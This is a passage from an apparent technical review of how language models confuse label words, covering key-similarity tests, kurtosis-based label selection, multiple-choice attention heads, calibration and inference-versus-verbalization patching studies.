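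The prompts in the TREC test showed each label once. If GPT2-XL had a similar mechanism, its heads might have made little use of the label keys in the setting where Wang and colleagues measured them. This is far from certain, because the effect was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts without repetition, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Attention also predicted GPT2-XL's answers fairly well with one demonstration per label. The test would still be worth repeating with several demonstrations per label.

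Ordinary label words also differ from "foo" and "bar" in that the model already associates them with certain texts. Gao and Gao measured this by running each prompt with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the labels swapped. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin in favour of the label that fitted the demonstrations was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. If the demonstrations contribute R and the meaning of the words contributes P, then R + P = 5.40 and R − P = 0.35, so R is about 2.9 and P is about 2.5.

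Nearly half of the margin therefore came from what the words mean and did not depend on the heads that match queries with label keys. Across four Qwen3 models, the ratio of P to R fell from 1.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both parts were about two and a half times as large as in the base model, but their ratio hardly changed.

The TREC labels are ordinary words too. GPT2-XL could have confused "Entity" with "Description" because it associates both words with the same kinds of question, however far apart their keys are. In a zero-shot prompt, this prior knowledge matters even more, because the model has no demonstrations to learn from.

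## The zero-shot test: synonym label sets in Llama 3 and Flan-T5

Li and colleagues studied which label words a prompt writer should choose when several sets of synonyms would fit a task. The zero-shot test of key similarity was a small part of that study. Wang and colleagues' explanation suggested choosing words whose keys are far apart.

### Thirty-one ways to name two stances

Li and colleagues collected the label words from nine English stance datasets. They added synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and from the language model Claude, then removed unsuitable suggestions by hand. This gave 31 label sets for each dataset with two categories and 62, 93 or 248 for those with more. These counts are all multiples of 31, so the same 31 pairs of words for the positive and negative stance probably recur in every dataset.

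The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any change in performance came from the label words. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Flan-T5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. In more than 95% of cases, the models answered with exactly one of the options.

Macro-F1 depended heavily on the choice of label words. The gap between the best and worst label sets was more than 0.1 for every model on every dataset, and it reached 0.60 for Llama 3.1 on one dataset with two categories. The table shows the range for the models and datasets in the key-similarity test.

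| Dataset | What the stance is about | Original labels | Macro-F1, Llama 3 | Macro-F1, Flan-T5-xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | Claims from debates | support, undermine | 0.738–0.869 | 0.836–0.940 |
| IBMCS | Topics from debates and Wikipedia | pro, con | 0.592–0.834 | 0.807–0.960 |
| Snopes | Claims from the news | agree, refute | 0.540–0.770 | 0.576–0.809 |
| SCD | Topics from debates | for, against | 0.639–0.759 | 0.449–0.776 |

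Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average. Explaining the labels in the prompt helped in some cases. It raised the score of Flan-T5's worst label set on Snopes ("for, against") from 0.577 to 0.657, but that of Llama 3's worst set ("supportive, opposed") only from 0.540 to 0.555. Both scores were still far below that of the best label set without an explanation, so unclear label meanings can't be the only reason the poor sets failed.

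### The eight correlations

For the key-similarity test, Li and colleagues used only the four datasets with two categories, because each label set then has a single pair of keys to compare. They computed the cosine similarity between the keys of the two label words in each layer, then calculated Spearman's correlation between this similarity and macro-F1 across the label sets. If similar keys cause confusion, label sets with higher similarity should have lower macro-F1, so the correlation should be negative.

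The 95% intervals in the table are not from the paper. They use a standard approximation and show roughly which true correlations are compatible with each result.

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Perspectrum | −0.0181 | 0.9244 | −0.38 to 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | IBMCS | −0.0051 | 0.9784 | −0.36 to 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | Snopes | −0.2791 | 0.1283 | −0.58 to 0.08 |
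| Llama 3 | SCD | −0.1696 | 0.3702 | −0.50 to 0.20 |
| Flan-T5-xl | Perspectrum | −0.0595 | 0.7503 | −0.41 to 0.30 |
| Flan-T5-xl | IBMCS | 0.0223 | 0.9047 | −0.33 to 0.37 |
| Flan-T5-xl | Snopes | −0.0209 | 0.9108 | −0.37 to 0.34 |
| Flan-T5-xl | SCD | −0.0992 | 0.5953 | −0.44 to 0.26 |

None of the correlations is significant. The strongest, for Llama 3 on Snopes, would not be significant even in a one-sided test for a negative correlation, which has a lower threshold.

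### What the null result can exclude

With 31 label sets, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.36 to be significant. The p-values imply that two of the Llama 3 tests used only 30 sets, which makes almost no difference. A test of this size would detect a true correlation of −0.3 only about 37% of the time, and one of −0.5 about 83% of the time.

The results are fairly good evidence against a strong relationship between this similarity measure and performance, since a correlation of −0.5 lies clearly outside six of the eight intervals. All eight include −0.3, so the test can't exclude a moderate relationship.

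The eight tests are far from independent, so together they are less informative than eight independent tests would be. If they were independent and the true correlation were −0.3 in every case, the chance that all eight would miss it would be only about 2%. In Llama 3, the label keys depend only on the text before them, which differs between datasets by no more than a few words, such as "claim" or "topic". The four Llama 3 tests therefore use nearly the same 31 cosines, assuming the datasets share their label sets.

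The performance scores are probably related across datasets too. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues compared the five worst label sets for each dataset and found some that Llama 3.1 handled badly on all nine datasets. If label sets tend to rank similarly across datasets, a chance result on one is likely to recur on the others.

Seven of the eight correlations are negative, as the explanation predicts, though four of the seven are within 0.06 of zero. If the tests were independent and there were no real relationship, at least seven would be negative only 3.5% of the time. But the tests share label sets, which makes it more likely that the signs agree by chance.

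In another test in the same paper, Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each prompt, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. Earlier research had found that prompts with lower perplexity work better, so perplexity should also have correlated negatively with performance. Six of the eight correlations were positive, and none was significant. A majority of correlations sharing a sign is therefore weak evidence with these label sets.

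The average correlation is −0.12 for Llama 3 and −0.04 for Flan-T5. If there is a relationship, it is more likely to be in Llama 3, and it is probably weak.

### How the two tests differ

Li and colleagues asked whether the few-shot finding "could be directly adopted to zero-shot" classification, and they changed several things at once, so this is not a failed replication of the test on TREC.

| | Few-shot test | Zero-shot test |
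|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT2-XL | Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-xl, both instruction-tuned |
| Task | Six question types | Two stances, in four datasets |
| Demonstrations | One per category | None |
| Comparison | 15 pairs of labels within one label set | About 31 label sets, with one pair each |
| Similarity of keys | Query-weighted distance | Cosine similarity |
| Performance measure | AUC for each pair | Macro-F1 for each label set |
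| Reported result | Two heatmaps that look similar | Eight correlations with p-values |

The zero-shot test has the advantage of covering two models and four datasets, and readers can judge the strength of the relationship from the numbers. Its main weaknesses are in what it measured.

#### Between label sets or within one

The TREC experiment measures which categories the model confuses most when the label words are fixed. Some of these categories are harder to tell apart than others, whatever their names, which could explain both similar keys and frequent errors. The zero-shot test on the stance datasets removes this confound because the texts and the two categories stay the same and only the names change.

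But changing the names also changes the queries, because the target position comes after the list of options and its query can depend on the label words. The TREC test used the same set of queries for all six keys. In the stance test, a label set with similar keys might still get large differences in attention if its queries vary more. A comparison between label sets therefore has to account for each prompt's queries separately.

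The label sets may also vary too little in key similarity. Li and colleagues chose words with opposite meanings, so the test includes no pairs that a human reader would find hard to tell apart. They didn't report the cosines. If these all fell between 0.90 and 0.93, for example, Spearman's correlation would still rank them from 1 to 31, and the ranking might mostly reflect differences too small to affect the model.

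#### F1 and constant preferences

In a task with two categories, every wrong answer gives one category in place of the other, whether the model confuses the labels or constantly prefers one of them. Both lower F1, so a low F1 alone is not evidence of confusion.

Suppose a dataset has 100 supporting and 100 opposing texts. With one label set, the model labels all the supporting texts correctly but calls 60 of the opposing texts "supportive". With another, it gets 67 texts in each category right. Macro-F1 is 0.67 in both cases. With the first label set, the model might give every supporting text a higher probability of "supportive" than any opposing text, so the AUC could be 1. With the second, the AUC can't be higher than 0.89, because the model makes errors in both directions.

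Constant preferences were evidently common in these experiments. According to the preprint by Li and colleagues, "supportive, opposed" was the worst label set for Llama 3.1 on seven of the nine datasets, and the model predicted "supportive" too often. The same pair was also the worst for Llama 3 on Snopes.

Key similarity is supposed to explain confusion, so variance in F1 that comes from preferences would weaken any observed correlation between key similarity and F1. For example, suppose preferences account for half of the variance in F1 and are unrelated to key similarity. If key similarity had a true correlation of −0.5 with the other half, its correlation with F1 would be about −0.35, just short of the threshold for significance.

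Preferences could even push the correlation in the opposite direction. As the label keys move apart, both the varying and the constant part of the attention-score gap can grow. Distant keys can therefore help a head distinguish the texts, which raises F1, but they can also bias it more strongly towards one label, which lowers F1. The two effects might partly cancel out. AUC would largely avoid this problem, and it requires only the models' probabilities for the two labels.

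#### The order of the options

Each label set has two possible orders, and Li and colleagues found that the order has a limited effect on average. But the effect is quite large compared with the differences between label sets. In Llama 3, changing the order on Snopes moved macro-F1 by 0.077 on average, while the standard deviation between label sets was about 0.055. On IBMCS, the figures were 0.070 and 0.055.

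A label set's rank depends heavily on which word comes first. In Llama 3, the order also changes the keys. The paper doesn't mention separate key-similarity tests for the two orders. Testing both would show whether, for the same words, an order that brings the keys closer together also lowers performance.

In Flan-T5, the order mattered less. The average change on these four datasets was between 0.015 and 0.031.

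#### No demonstrations to collect from

In few-shot prompts, the label keys mainly carry the category of the preceding example, but a zero-shot prompt has no examples. The zero-shot test therefore examines a different claim, that label words with similar keys cause confusion even without examples. This claim and the few-shot explanation could each be true without the other. For instance, similar label words could cause confusion in a zero-shot prompt, while the examples in a few-shot prompt could outweigh that similarity. A separate question is whether a zero-shot model selects its answer by attending to the listed labels at all.

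#### Which keys

Li and colleagues report one correlation per model and dataset, but a single token in Llama 3 8B has 256 keys, from eight key heads in each of 32 layers. They extracted the keys in each layer but did not specify how they combined the layers into one similarity score, or how they handled label words that the model splits into several tokens.

If they averaged the cosines over all layers, a relationship in a few important heads could easily disappear. A separate correlation for each layer would show whether this happened. However, with 32 layers and a threshold of 0.05, one or two correlations would probably be significant by chance.

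For Flan-T5, it is also unclear which attention they used. The label words have one set of keys in the encoder's self-attention, where other prompt words can attend to them, and another in cross-attention, where the decoder attends to the encoder's output. The cross-attention keys are the closest equivalent of those in the few-shot explanation, because the decoder uses them when it generates the answer.

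Both kinds of key can change with the text, so a label set can have a different cosine for every text, and the experimenter has to choose how to average them. Llama 3 doesn't have this problem.

Yue Li's doctoral thesis, *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification* (2026), includes the same test with identical numbers but gives no further detail on the layers or on Flan-T5's attention. The paper's public code repository is the obvious place to check both points. Until someone does, the Flan-T5 result in particular is hard to interpret.

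### Outlier neurons as a predictor

After the tests of perplexity and key similarity, Li and colleagues looked at the feed-forward networks instead. Inside such a network, an activation function produces thousands of intermediate numbers for each token, which researchers call neuron activations. They recorded these activations in the last decoder layer for the first token of the model's answer, and measured how much a few extreme values dominate. The measure was kurtosis:

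Kurtosis = E[(N − μ)⁴] / (E[(N − μ)²])²

Here N is a neuron's activation, μ is the mean activation across all neurons in the layer, and E is also an average over those neurons. The fourth power gives extreme values much more weight. If half of 100 neurons have an activation of 1 and half have −1, the kurtosis is 1. If 99 have an activation of 0 and one has 10, the kurtosis is 98. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

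For each label set, they averaged the kurtosis over a dataset's validation texts and compared the average with macro-F1. On the four datasets from the key-similarity test, the correlations were much stronger.

| Dataset | Llama 3: key similarity | Llama 3: kurtosis | Flan-T5-xl: key similarity | Flan-T5-xl: kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | −0.02 | −0.49 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| IBMCS | −0.01 | −0.38 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
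| Snopes | −0.28 | −0.44 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
| SCD | −0.17 | −0.42 | −0.10 | 0.24 |

Seven of the eight kurtosis correlations are significant, all of them negative, so label sets that produce fewer extreme activations tend to give better results. The F1 scores are evidently reliable enough to reveal a correlation of about −0.4, so random errors in them can't be the only reason key similarity predicted performance so poorly.

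Kurtosis isn't necessarily the better predictor in every case. For Llama 3 on Snopes, the estimate is −0.44 for kurtosis (95% interval −0.68 to −0.10) and −0.28 for key similarity (95% interval −0.58 to 0.08). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Exceptions

The three main models give 33 kurtosis correlations across nine stance and two topic classification datasets. Of these, 28 are negative, and the paper marks 21 as significant. Some of the marks don't fit the numbers of label sets in the paper. For the ARC debate dataset, which has 62 label sets, the paper marks a correlation of −0.171 in Llama 3.1 as significant but not one of −0.574 in Flan-T5. Recalculating significance from the published coefficients gives 20 significant results.

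The pattern is weakest in Flan-T5, which accounts for four of the five positive correlations. Li and colleagues attribute the one on AGNews, a news dataset, to Flan-T5 having been trained on that dataset. The model had probably learned the task's original label words, so the kurtosis of other label sets may not have mattered much. This doesn't explain the positive correlations on SCD and two other datasets, because they did not find those datasets in Flan-T5's training data.

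#### Choosing labels by kurtosis

Li and colleagues turned the finding into a method for choosing label words, which they call LOADS. It has three steps:

1. List candidate label sets, with the categories in the same order in each.
2. Run the model on 100 unlabelled texts with each label set, and average the kurtosis in the last decoder layer.
3. Choose the label set with the lowest average.

The method needs no correct answers and no training. On two datasets, the five best-ranked label sets stayed the same whether the sample contained 50 or 1,000 texts.

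The tests of LOADS covered five models, including Gemma 2 9B and the larger Flan-T5-xxl. LOADS beat the datasets' original labels in 41 of 55 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. It did better in 21 of the 22 comparisons with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3's macro-F1 on IBMCS rose from 0.549 to 0.768 when "endorse, deny" replaced "pro, con". The other three models improved in only 20 of 33 comparisons, and some of their losses were large, such as Flan-T5-xxl's drop from 0.760 to 0.616 on SCD.

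The original labels are a fairly easy baseline to beat for the Llama models. On the validation data, the average label set did better than the original one on six of the nine stance datasets for both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. A random choice from the list would therefore often have improved results too. A comparison with random choices would show how much of the gain comes from choosing by kurtosis.

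Li and colleagues also chose labels by leaving out the options and taking the candidate words to which the model gave the highest probability. These labels rarely gave the best result and sometimes did very badly. Llama 3 scored 0.331 on Snopes with them, compared with 0.439 for the original labels and 0.552 for LOADS. A word that the model is likely to produce by itself is not necessarily a good option to offer.

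#### What kurtosis says about errors

LOADS selected "endorse, deny" for Llama 3 on every stance dataset, but often selected different words for other models. The kurtosis of a label set thus seems to depend more on the model than on the texts. Li and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how the model represents the task, but they leave this question to future research.

Kurtosis is not yet a rival explanation of label confusion. The study compared it with F1, so it could be related to confusion, to a constant preference, or to both. The study also didn't change the activations to see whether the answers improved. Outlier neurons in the last layer might result from problems that began much earlier.

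Kurtosis also has the advantage of being measured later. Llama 3's label keys can't reflect how the model handles the text to classify, whereas kurtosis is measured on the last layer's activations, after nearly all the processing, as the model produces its answer. It isn't surprising that kurtosis predicts performance better, even if we learn less about the cause from it.

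## How models choose from a list of options without examples

The null result for synonym label sets leaves open how a zero-shot model chooses among the options in its prompt. It might match a query at the target position with keys in the list, or it might hardly use the list at all. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter:

> Question: Which of these animals lays eggs?
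>
> Options:
>
> A. Dog
>
> B. Hen
>
> C. Horse
>
> D. Rabbit
>
> Answer: ← *target position*

A head at the target position could attend to an option's letter, to its content, such as "Hen", or to the end of its line. These positions carry different information, because each can attend only to earlier text. The vector at "B" can reflect the question and option A, but not the word "Hen" that follows it. The vector at the end of the line can reflect the whole option and, since the question comes first, how well the option answers it.

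### How Chinchilla finds the letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark without examples. They chose six topics that the model handled well, to study how it finds the right letter rather than what it knows. Finding the letter is hard in itself. Even with five examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the large version was right 68% of the time.

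In the model, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's score relative to the other three. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a prompt with a different right answer made the model mostly switch to that answer.

The model chooses an option mainly through two kinds of attention heads. "Content gatherers" attend from the target position to the last tokens of the correct option's content. Their output changes the queries of later heads, called "correct letter heads", which attend to the correct letter and raise its probability. The key at a letter can't contain information about the content that follows it, so the correct letter heads must locate the letter in some other way.

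To find out how, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average and its deviation from the average, which gives the dot product four terms:

q·k = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, and q̄·δk is the constant preference that the query-weighted distance leaves out. In practice, only δq·δk identified the right letter. This supports Wang and colleagues' decision to subtract the mean query.

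The deviations could be reduced from 128 dimensions to three without making the heads less effective. The differences between four fixed points never span more than three dimensions, so this result mainly shows that, for these heads, each letter has nearly the same key in every prompt. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the key of the right letter but were more scattered.

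In every correct letter head, the average queries and keys overlapped considerably for at least two letters, which could make the head confuse them. Lieberum and colleagues did not compare this overlap with Chinchilla's mistakes, so it isn't known whether the model mixes up those letters more often.

One hypothesis was that the keys encode a letter's place in the list, such as "second item". If they encoded only that, replacing the letters would make no difference. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Place in the list is therefore only part of what the keys encode, and the rest seems specific to the familiar letters.

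The keys for the replacement labels differed from the average key in mostly the same directions as the original keys did, but by smaller amounts. The cosine similarity between the old and new deviations would therefore be high, even though the new keys produced smaller differences in attention.

The account also has gaps. The two heads with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once later layers could respond to the change. When B was the right answer, patching in almost any of the 45 components by itself made B less likely, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain.

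### The query-key score

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, tested whether the match between one query and a few keys already gives the answer. For a single attention head, they defined the query-key score of option i as

S(i) = q·k(tᵢ)

Here q is the query at the target position and k(tᵢ) is the key at the end-of-line token after option i. The score uses both vectors as they are before the rotary encoding, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the tokens are. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer.

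They chose the most accurate head on 5% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Besides MMLU, they used CosmosQA (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text) and HaluDialogue (choosing a suitable reply). Every question also had the options "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct.

In tests of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a single head often did better than the model's own zero-shot answers. Across eight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 and the four datasets, the head was more accurate in 28 of 32 comparisons. The gain was 27.4 points for Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag and 49.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B on HaluDialogue, where the model's own answers were right only 18.9% of the time. In the other four comparisons, all from the two versions of Llama 3 70B, the head did worse by less than one point. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was a clearer exception,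 since its best head did worse than its zero-shot answers in several cases.

These gains don't necessarily mean that the head distinguishes the options better. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested PriDe, which estimates a model's constant preference for each letter and corrects for it. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Model's own answers | Own answers, corrected for letter preference | Best head's query-key score |
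|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |

In this model, the correction does about as well as the head on all four datasets, so most of the head's advantage could come from a weaker preference for particular letters. But in Llama 2 7B, the correction lowered accuracy on MMLU from 26.7% to 15.5%, while the best head reached 33.6%.

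The score leaves out position, so it differs from the attention score the model uses, but the two give similar results. When Tulchinskii and colleagues used real attention weights at the same tokens, the best head of Llama 3.1 8B was within one point of the figures above on three datasets and about four points lower on HellaSwag.

### Do the answers depend on these heads?

Tulchinskii and colleagues use the term "select-and-copy heads" for attention heads that pick out the right option and pass on its information. To test whether the model needs these heads, they set the output of every head with an above-chance query-key score to zero. Accuracy in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to chance.

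The result was weaker in models with further training. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing the same number of random heads sometimes did about as much damage. These cases are more relevant because the zero-shot test of label keys also used instruction-tuned models. Setting outputs to zero is also a crude intervention because it can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to choosing an option.

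The distilled model can answer wrongly even when its best head picks the right option. Depending on the dataset, the head was right on 24% to 48% of the questions that the model got wrong, so similar keys in that head can't have caused those errors. The head also picked a wrong option on 3% to 12% of the questions that the model got right.

### Which token represents an option

The end-of-line token and the full stop after an option's content gave the best results. Averaging the score over all the content tokens worked poorly. The option's letter worked only in some models. Tulchinskii and colleagues call it "almost useless" in zero-shot prompts, although certain heads did well with it when the prompt contained five examples.

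They describe this as consistent with the Chinchilla study, but that seems wrong, because Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the letters in zero-shot prompts. The two studies may have detected different steps of the process. A head can match a letter's key only if its query already encodes which option is right, whereas a key at the end of the line can also help determine which one is right. So the end-of-line score is closer to what the content gatherers do.

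Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found further evidence that choosing an option and choosing its letter are separate steps. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read information from the internal vectors of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. In the middle layers, a probe at the line break after the last option could predict which option the model would choose. When they shuffled the letters but left the contents in order, the probe still identified the position of the right option but not its new letter. Probes could read the letter only in late layers, close to the answer.

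The line break after each option also carries a signal for whether that option is right. Wong and colleagues changed only this signal, so that it marked a wrong option as right and the right one as wrong. This raised the score of the wrong option's letter by 75% to 87% of the difference between its scores in a prompt where it was wrong and one where it was right in Llama, and by 38% to 45% in Qwen. A probe could easily read a signal for the winning option at the end of the whole list, but patching that signal had almost no effect, so the model evidently didn't use it in that form.

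A high query-key score doesn't show that the model compared the question with the option at the target position. The model could have compared them earlier, while processing the option, and encoded in the end-of-line key that the option is right. Almost the same query could then find the answer to every question. The keys would change from question to question, unlike label keys in a few-shot prompt with fixed demonstrations.

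In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the later step in three open models, mostly with three examples in the prompt. Using patching in the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, they traced the choice between the letters A to D mainly to a single attention head in layer 24. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave higher probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. This would fit the idea that Chinchilla's letter keys partly encode position in the list.

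### Different symbols, different attention

The choice of symbols also affects how clearly the heads favour one option. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They identified heads that attend strongly to the option symbols and seem to copy one of them. For each set of symbols, they measured the attention margin, the difference between the largest and second-largest attention weights on the options.

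| Symbols | V*Bench: margin | V*Bench: accuracy | A-OKVQA: margin | A-OKVQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% | 0.609 | 87.5% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.648 | 79.6% | 0.596 | 87.6% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7% | – | – |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% | 0.526 | 85.7% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.934 on V*Bench and 0.930 on A-OKVQA. Both correlations are strong, but they come from only five and four points, respectively, and the usual test would give p-values of about 0.02 and 0.07. A-OKVQA is the fairer test because Rosenthal and colleagues chose the heads on V*Bench. On A-OKVQA, the set with the lowest margin has higher accuracy than the set with the next lowest, the reverse of what the correlation predicts.

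This comparison changed only the names of the options, as did the zero-shot test on stance datasets. Rosenthal and colleagues found a relationship using attention weights in heads that handle the options. There was no relationship in the stance test, which used the cosine similarity of keys.

A head can produce a large margin without distant keys if its queries vary strongly or if it gives the options more attention overall. The margin also doesn't measure whether the favoured option is right. The symbols may affect accuracy for other reasons too. For example, a tokeniser can merge a letter with the bracket before it, which greatly reduced accuracy in some of the models. Rosenthal and colleagues kept the punctuation fixed when they compared margins, but this doesn't make the symbols equally familiar to the models.

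### When the options are words

In a multiple-choice question, a letter such as "B" is unrelated to the content of its option, so the model has to choose an option by its content and then use the list to find the matching letter. In a stance prompt, "deny" is both the content of the option and the answer, so the model doesn't need the second step. It might not need the list much either, because it could produce "deny" from what it has learned about the word's meaning, without attending to the option.

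*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to choosing a label word. Llama 70B had to pick an item from a list, such as the only fruit, and answer with the item itself. Certain heads in the middle layers attended from the target position to the item that matched the request.

To test what these "filter heads" do, the researchers took the heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and patched them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. When the new list also contained a fruit, the model ranked it above the other items in 86% of cases. Because a head's query can affect its output only through the attention weights, this is direct evidence that matching queries with keys in the list can determine the answer in a zero-shot prompt.

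The researchers found the heads with categories of objects, but the same heads also worked for some other requests.

| What the model had to find | Share of cases in which the patched queries decided the answer |
|---|---|
| An object of a given category | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4% |

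So the heads seem to match meanings rather than sounds. Labels such as "support" and "deny" differ in meaning, so similar heads could plausibly distinguish between them. But "find the fruit" names the category, while in stance classification the model has to infer from the text whether to look for "support" or "deny". The filter experiments don't test that step.

The patched queries worked well when the list came before the question, but poorly when the question came first. In that order, the model could evaluate each item while processing it and store the result in the item's vector, much like the signal that Wong and colleagues found at line breaks.

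The stance prompts put the text to classify after the options, so if Llama 3 selects a label by matching, the information about the text has to come from the query. The filter experiments that put the list first are therefore a better guide to these prompts than most multiple-choice studies, which put the question before the options.

A model can also match a word and a text in the opposite direction, with the label word supplying the query and the text supplying the key. *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (2025) examines whether a statement follows from a set of premises, with "true" and "false" as the possible answers. Its score multiplies the query at the answer word by the key at the end of the statement, so the similarity of two label keys has no direct effect on the score.

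These studies suggest that matching can matter in zero-shot prompts even if the similarity of label keys, averaged over all heads, does not predict label confusion. This is an inference, because none of the studies compared label-key similarity with confusion between label words. It rests partly on how few heads seem to be involved. In Chinchilla, the 32 heads with large direct effects made up 0.6% of all heads. By contrast, all 28 heads in the first layer of the distilled model that Tulchinskii and colleagues examined gave option A the highest score, whatever the right answer was.

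Averaging key similarity over all heads could hide a strong effect in a few of them. Suppose that macro-F1 in Llama 3 8B depended entirely on key similarity in 10 of its 256 key heads, all equally important, and that similarity varied independently from head to head. The correlation between macro-F1 and the average over all heads would then have a magnitude of √(10/256), or about 0.2, well below the 0.36 needed for significance in the stance test. In a real model, similarities in different heads are probably positively correlated to some extent, which would make the average more informative.

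The relevant keys might also be at the tokens just after the label words. For multiple-choice options, the full stop and the line break after the content worked better than the letter, partly because the letter comes before the content and so can't reflect it. A label word doesn't have that problem, since its last token can represent the whole word. But a model that has learned to collect an option's meaning at the punctuation mark after it might do the same with "support" and "deny". The keys at the closing quotation marks or commas would then matter more than those at the words themselves.

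## Other explanations of label confusion

A model can mix up two categories even if its attention heads clearly distinguish their label keys. It might favour one answer, misread the text, or read the text correctly and still produce the wrong word. Sometimes the categories themselves are unclear. These errors arise in different places, so different changes should fix them.

### Constant label preferences

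Work on label preferences is older than the proposal about keys. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that few-shot models often favour a particular label even when the text to classify is blank or meaningless. This preference can come from the order and frequency of the labels in the demonstrations, or from how common a label word is in general.

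Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the model's preference for each label on a text without content, such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's probability on the text without content. For example, if "N/A" gets a probability of 0.8 for "Entity" and 0.2 for "Description", a question with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.875 and 1.5, so the answer changes from "Entity" to "Description". Later methods estimate the preference from other artificial texts or from the model's average output on real ones.

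In this example, the division multiplies the odds of "Entity" over "Description" by 0.25 for every question, so the AUC doesn't change. Calibration therefore separates the two explanations fairly cleanly, because it should remove errors from a constant preference but can't remove confusion as Wang and colleagues measured it, whether or not similar keys cause it.

Calibration is now a standard baseline, but recent results show its limits. Cho and colleagues found that a method that ignores the label words' probabilities did about 20% better than the best of three calibration methods. Liu found that contextual calibration corrected a label bias in an arithmetic task but left a gap of 40 percentage points in a task about cats and dogs.

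### Errors before the model chooses a word

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) proposes that a few-shot model classifies in two steps. An inference step works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, and a verbalization step turns it into one of the label words from the demonstrations. If the model confuses two categories in the inference step, better label words won't help.

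Tao and colleagues tested this by patching. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first run used the labels "true" and "false", and the model was about to answer "true". The second run used a different pair of sentences, with "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and the model was about to answer "dog". They copied the vector at the target position from the first run into the second. If that vector contains the answer but not yet the word, the second run should now produce "cat", which neither run would have produced alone.

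Copying the vector in layers 1 to 17 of Gemma-7B mostly left the answer as "dog". Copying it in layers 18 to 20 changed the answer to "cat" in at least 70% of cases for nearly all the label sets tested. From layer 21 on, "true" gradually replaced "cat" as the answer, presumably because the copied vector already contained the word. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, and so did tasks with film reviews and news topics.

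The evidence for a separate inference step is fairly strong, but the answer may still depend partly on the original labels. When classifying news into four topics, the patched model sometimes produced words such as "science" and "technology", which were in neither label set but were close in meaning to the original label "sci/tech".

It's also unclear how much confusion arises in this step. Tao and colleagues worked mainly with cases where accuracy was above 0.7, and they didn't examine which categories the models mixed up. In Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier that used a middle layer was considerably more accurate than the model's own answers, so at least some errors seem to arise later.

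If confusion persists after the label words are changed, either the inference step or similar keys could be responsible, because label keys in few-shot prompts mainly carry the category of the preceding demonstration. Comparing the two categories' vectors at the target position just before verbalization would be more informative. These vectors should already overlap if the inference step is at fault, but should still be distinct if the model fails only when it matches its answer with a label.

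### Overlap in the final hidden state

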